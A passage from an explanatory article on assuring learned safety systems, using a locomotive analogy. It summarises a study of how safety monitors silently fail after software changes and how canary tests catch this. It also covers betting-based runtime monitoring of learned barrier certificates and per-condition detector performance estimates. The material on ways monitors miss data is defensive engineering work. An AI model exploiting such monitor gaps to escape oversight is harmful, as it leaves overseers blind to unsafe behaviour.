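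| What went wrong | Cases | Equivalent on the locomotive |
|---|---|---|
| The data moved to a place the monitor did not read | 5 | A new driver puts the distance in another field, and the monitor keeps reading the old one |
| A positive result did not lead to action | 5 | The monitor detects an obstacle, but its braking request does not reach the brakes |
| The monitor used the wrong one of several sources | 4 | It reads the camera's estimate of the distance instead of the laser's measurement |
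| The check did not cover a new type of input, or ran before the input was available | 4 | Engineers add a second laser, but the monitor never reads its data |

Liao confirmed each failure by running the versions before and after the repair with a "canary", a harmless marker that the monitor should recognise. The test placed the marker only in the part of the data affected by the repair, then recorded whether the monitor received it and, where relevant, whether the system took the right action. Both checks matter because in the NeMo case the detector found the marker but nothing blocked it. In five cases that Liao examined more closely, ordinary functional tests passed despite the failure.

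Engineers could test the locomotive in a similar way while it stands in the workshop, by replaying a laser scan of a wagon 30 metres away through the updated software. The monitor should read 30 metres, and the brakes should receive a command. The scan must not also reach the monitor by an old route, because the test could then pass even if the new route is broken. The test takes little time, so engineers could run it after every update.

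The study does not show how common such failures are, because Liao selected cases that were easy to reproduce. A random batch of 55 software changes contained no confirmed case. A later search through 300 recent change proposals found one more, with three still under examination. The study also does not prove that updates broke monitors that had once worked, because it compares only a faulty version with its repair. Eight of the 18 cases involved new kinds of input that an existing policy did not yet cover. Fixed railway message formats would prevent some of these failures, but numbering and timeouts would not catch a correctly formatted message that the monitor misinterprets.

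### Auditing a learned safety certificate in operation

Engineers can also collect evidence after the system enters service, as Cao, Wu and colleagues (2026) do in *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates*. This kind of certificate is a learned function B that assigns a non-negative risk score to each state of the system, with a score of at least 1 in every unsafe state. The key condition is that, from any safe state, the score does not rise on average at the next step. If this holds and the system starts with a score of 0.05, the probability that it ever becomes unsafe is at most 5 per cent.

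When a neural network learns B from data, the condition may be false in states that the data did not cover. It may also become false when the environment changes. The method of Cao and colleagues tests the condition by repeatedly betting that the score will rise. The bettor starts with a capital M of 1, and after each step the capital becomes

M × (1 + λδ)

where δ is the change in the score and λ is the stake, chosen before the change is known. With a stake of 5, a rise from 0.10 to 0.12 multiplies the capital by 1.1, and a fall from 0.12 to 0.10 multiplies it by 0.9. A limit on the stake prevents the capital from becoming negative.

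If the certificate's condition holds, the bets cannot make money on average. By Ville's inequality, an alarm set at 20 times the starting capital then has at most a 5 per cent chance of going off during the whole run, however often the system checks. With an ordinary statistical test, each repeated check would add to the risk of a false alarm.

The researchers simulated 1,000 runs of 400 steps from each of 1,000 starting states. With valid certificates and the 5 per cent limit, the false-alarm rate was at most 0.9 per cent from any starting state. For another system with an invalid certificate, the alarm rate exceeded 5 per cent from 79 per cent of the starting states. A simpler method, which raises an alarm when B reaches 20 times its initial value, had an alarm rate above 5 per cent from only 24 per cent of them.

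Cao and colleagues then tested the method on a robot arm controlled by a pre-trained model that turns images and instructions into movements. They introduced six faults, such as rotating the commanded direction by 180 degrees or pushing the hand with a constant force. An alarm set the motion command to zero and locked the arm. Without this stop, 83 of 180 runs with faults left the permitted workspace, compared with 19 with it. No alarms occurred in the runs without faults. Evaluating the certificate and updating the bets took 0.43 milliseconds per step.

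About a third of this reduction came from lowering the alarm threshold at the start of each run, which raised the maximum probability of a false alarm from the nominal 10 per cent to 27 per cent. With a constant threshold that kept the 10 per cent limit, the arm left the workspace in 40 runs instead of 19. In some runs it left within 35 to 39 steps, before the bets had accumulated enough evidence to raise an alarm.

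An alarm also does not always mean danger. In one simulation, a disturbance made the certificate invalid and triggered alarms in 47 per cent of runs, but the system never became unsafe. The method is therefore better for checking a safety argument than for deciding when to brake. On the locomotive, engineers could use the same kind of bet to test whether the brakes still perform as the safety case assumes, with each routine stop as one observation. The braking rule would still react immediately to obstacles.

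### Estimating performance situation by situation

An average over all conditions can hide a weakness, as with the 20 trials in fog. In *CUBICS*, Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026) keep a separate estimate for each combination of conditions, such as weather and time of day. They propose collecting the data in shadow mode or behind a safety monitor, where the learned model's errors cannot cause harm. If the conditions are uncertain, the method divides an observation between the possible situations. For example, with an 80 per cent chance of rain, a missed person counts as 0.8 of a miss in rain and 0.2 of a miss in dry weather.

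The researchers applied this to an object detector and 10,000 labelled images from cars:

| Conditions | People detected | People missed | Estimated detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 16,101 | 8,549 | 65% |
| Clear, daytime | 2,758 | 1,484 | 65% |
| Rain, night | 218 | 157 | 58% |
| Fog, dawn or dusk | 5 | 17 | 25% |

The overall figure is almost the same as the clear-day figure and does not show the poor result in fog. But the fog images contained only 22 people, several of whom may have been in the same picture, so the true rate could be much higher or lower than 25 per cent.

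Herd and colleagues calculate each estimate as (detected + 1)/(total + 2), which pulls estimates from small samples towards 50 per cent. For people in fog, this gives 6/24, or 25 per cent. The only truck in the foggy night images went undetected, and the formula gives 33 per cent instead of zero. They also calculate an uncertainty of 2/(total + 2), which is 0.67 for the truck and 0.08 for people in fog. Engineers can use these figures to decide where to collect more data, or where to restrict operation until they have it. A high estimate alone is not enough, since it could come from only a few observations.

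Mislabelled conditions can make a situation where the system performs poorly look safer. When the researchers deliberately labelled some clear-day results as fog, the estimate for fog rose noticeably, even with a small proportion of wrong labels. A locomotive that failed to recognise fog could corrupt its own statistics in the same way.

The number of situations also grows quickly. Six conditions with four possible values each give 4⁶ = 4,096 combinations. Engineers would need 3,000 trials for each, or more than 12 million in total, to support a miss rate of 0.1 per cent in every combination. They would have to combine similar situations, which could again hide differences between them. The method also assumes a constant failure rate within each situation and gives old and new observations equal weight, so a gradual decline in performance could go unnoticed. Herd and colleagues exclude unanticipated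 adversarial conditions, for which past frequencies are no guide.

Unlike the images in this study, a locomotive's recordings have no labels showing when the detector was wrong. Comparing the camera with the laser would reveal many of the network's misses, but not obstacles that both missed. To find those, people would have to review a sample of the recordings, including journeys on which neither the network nor the monitor reported anything.
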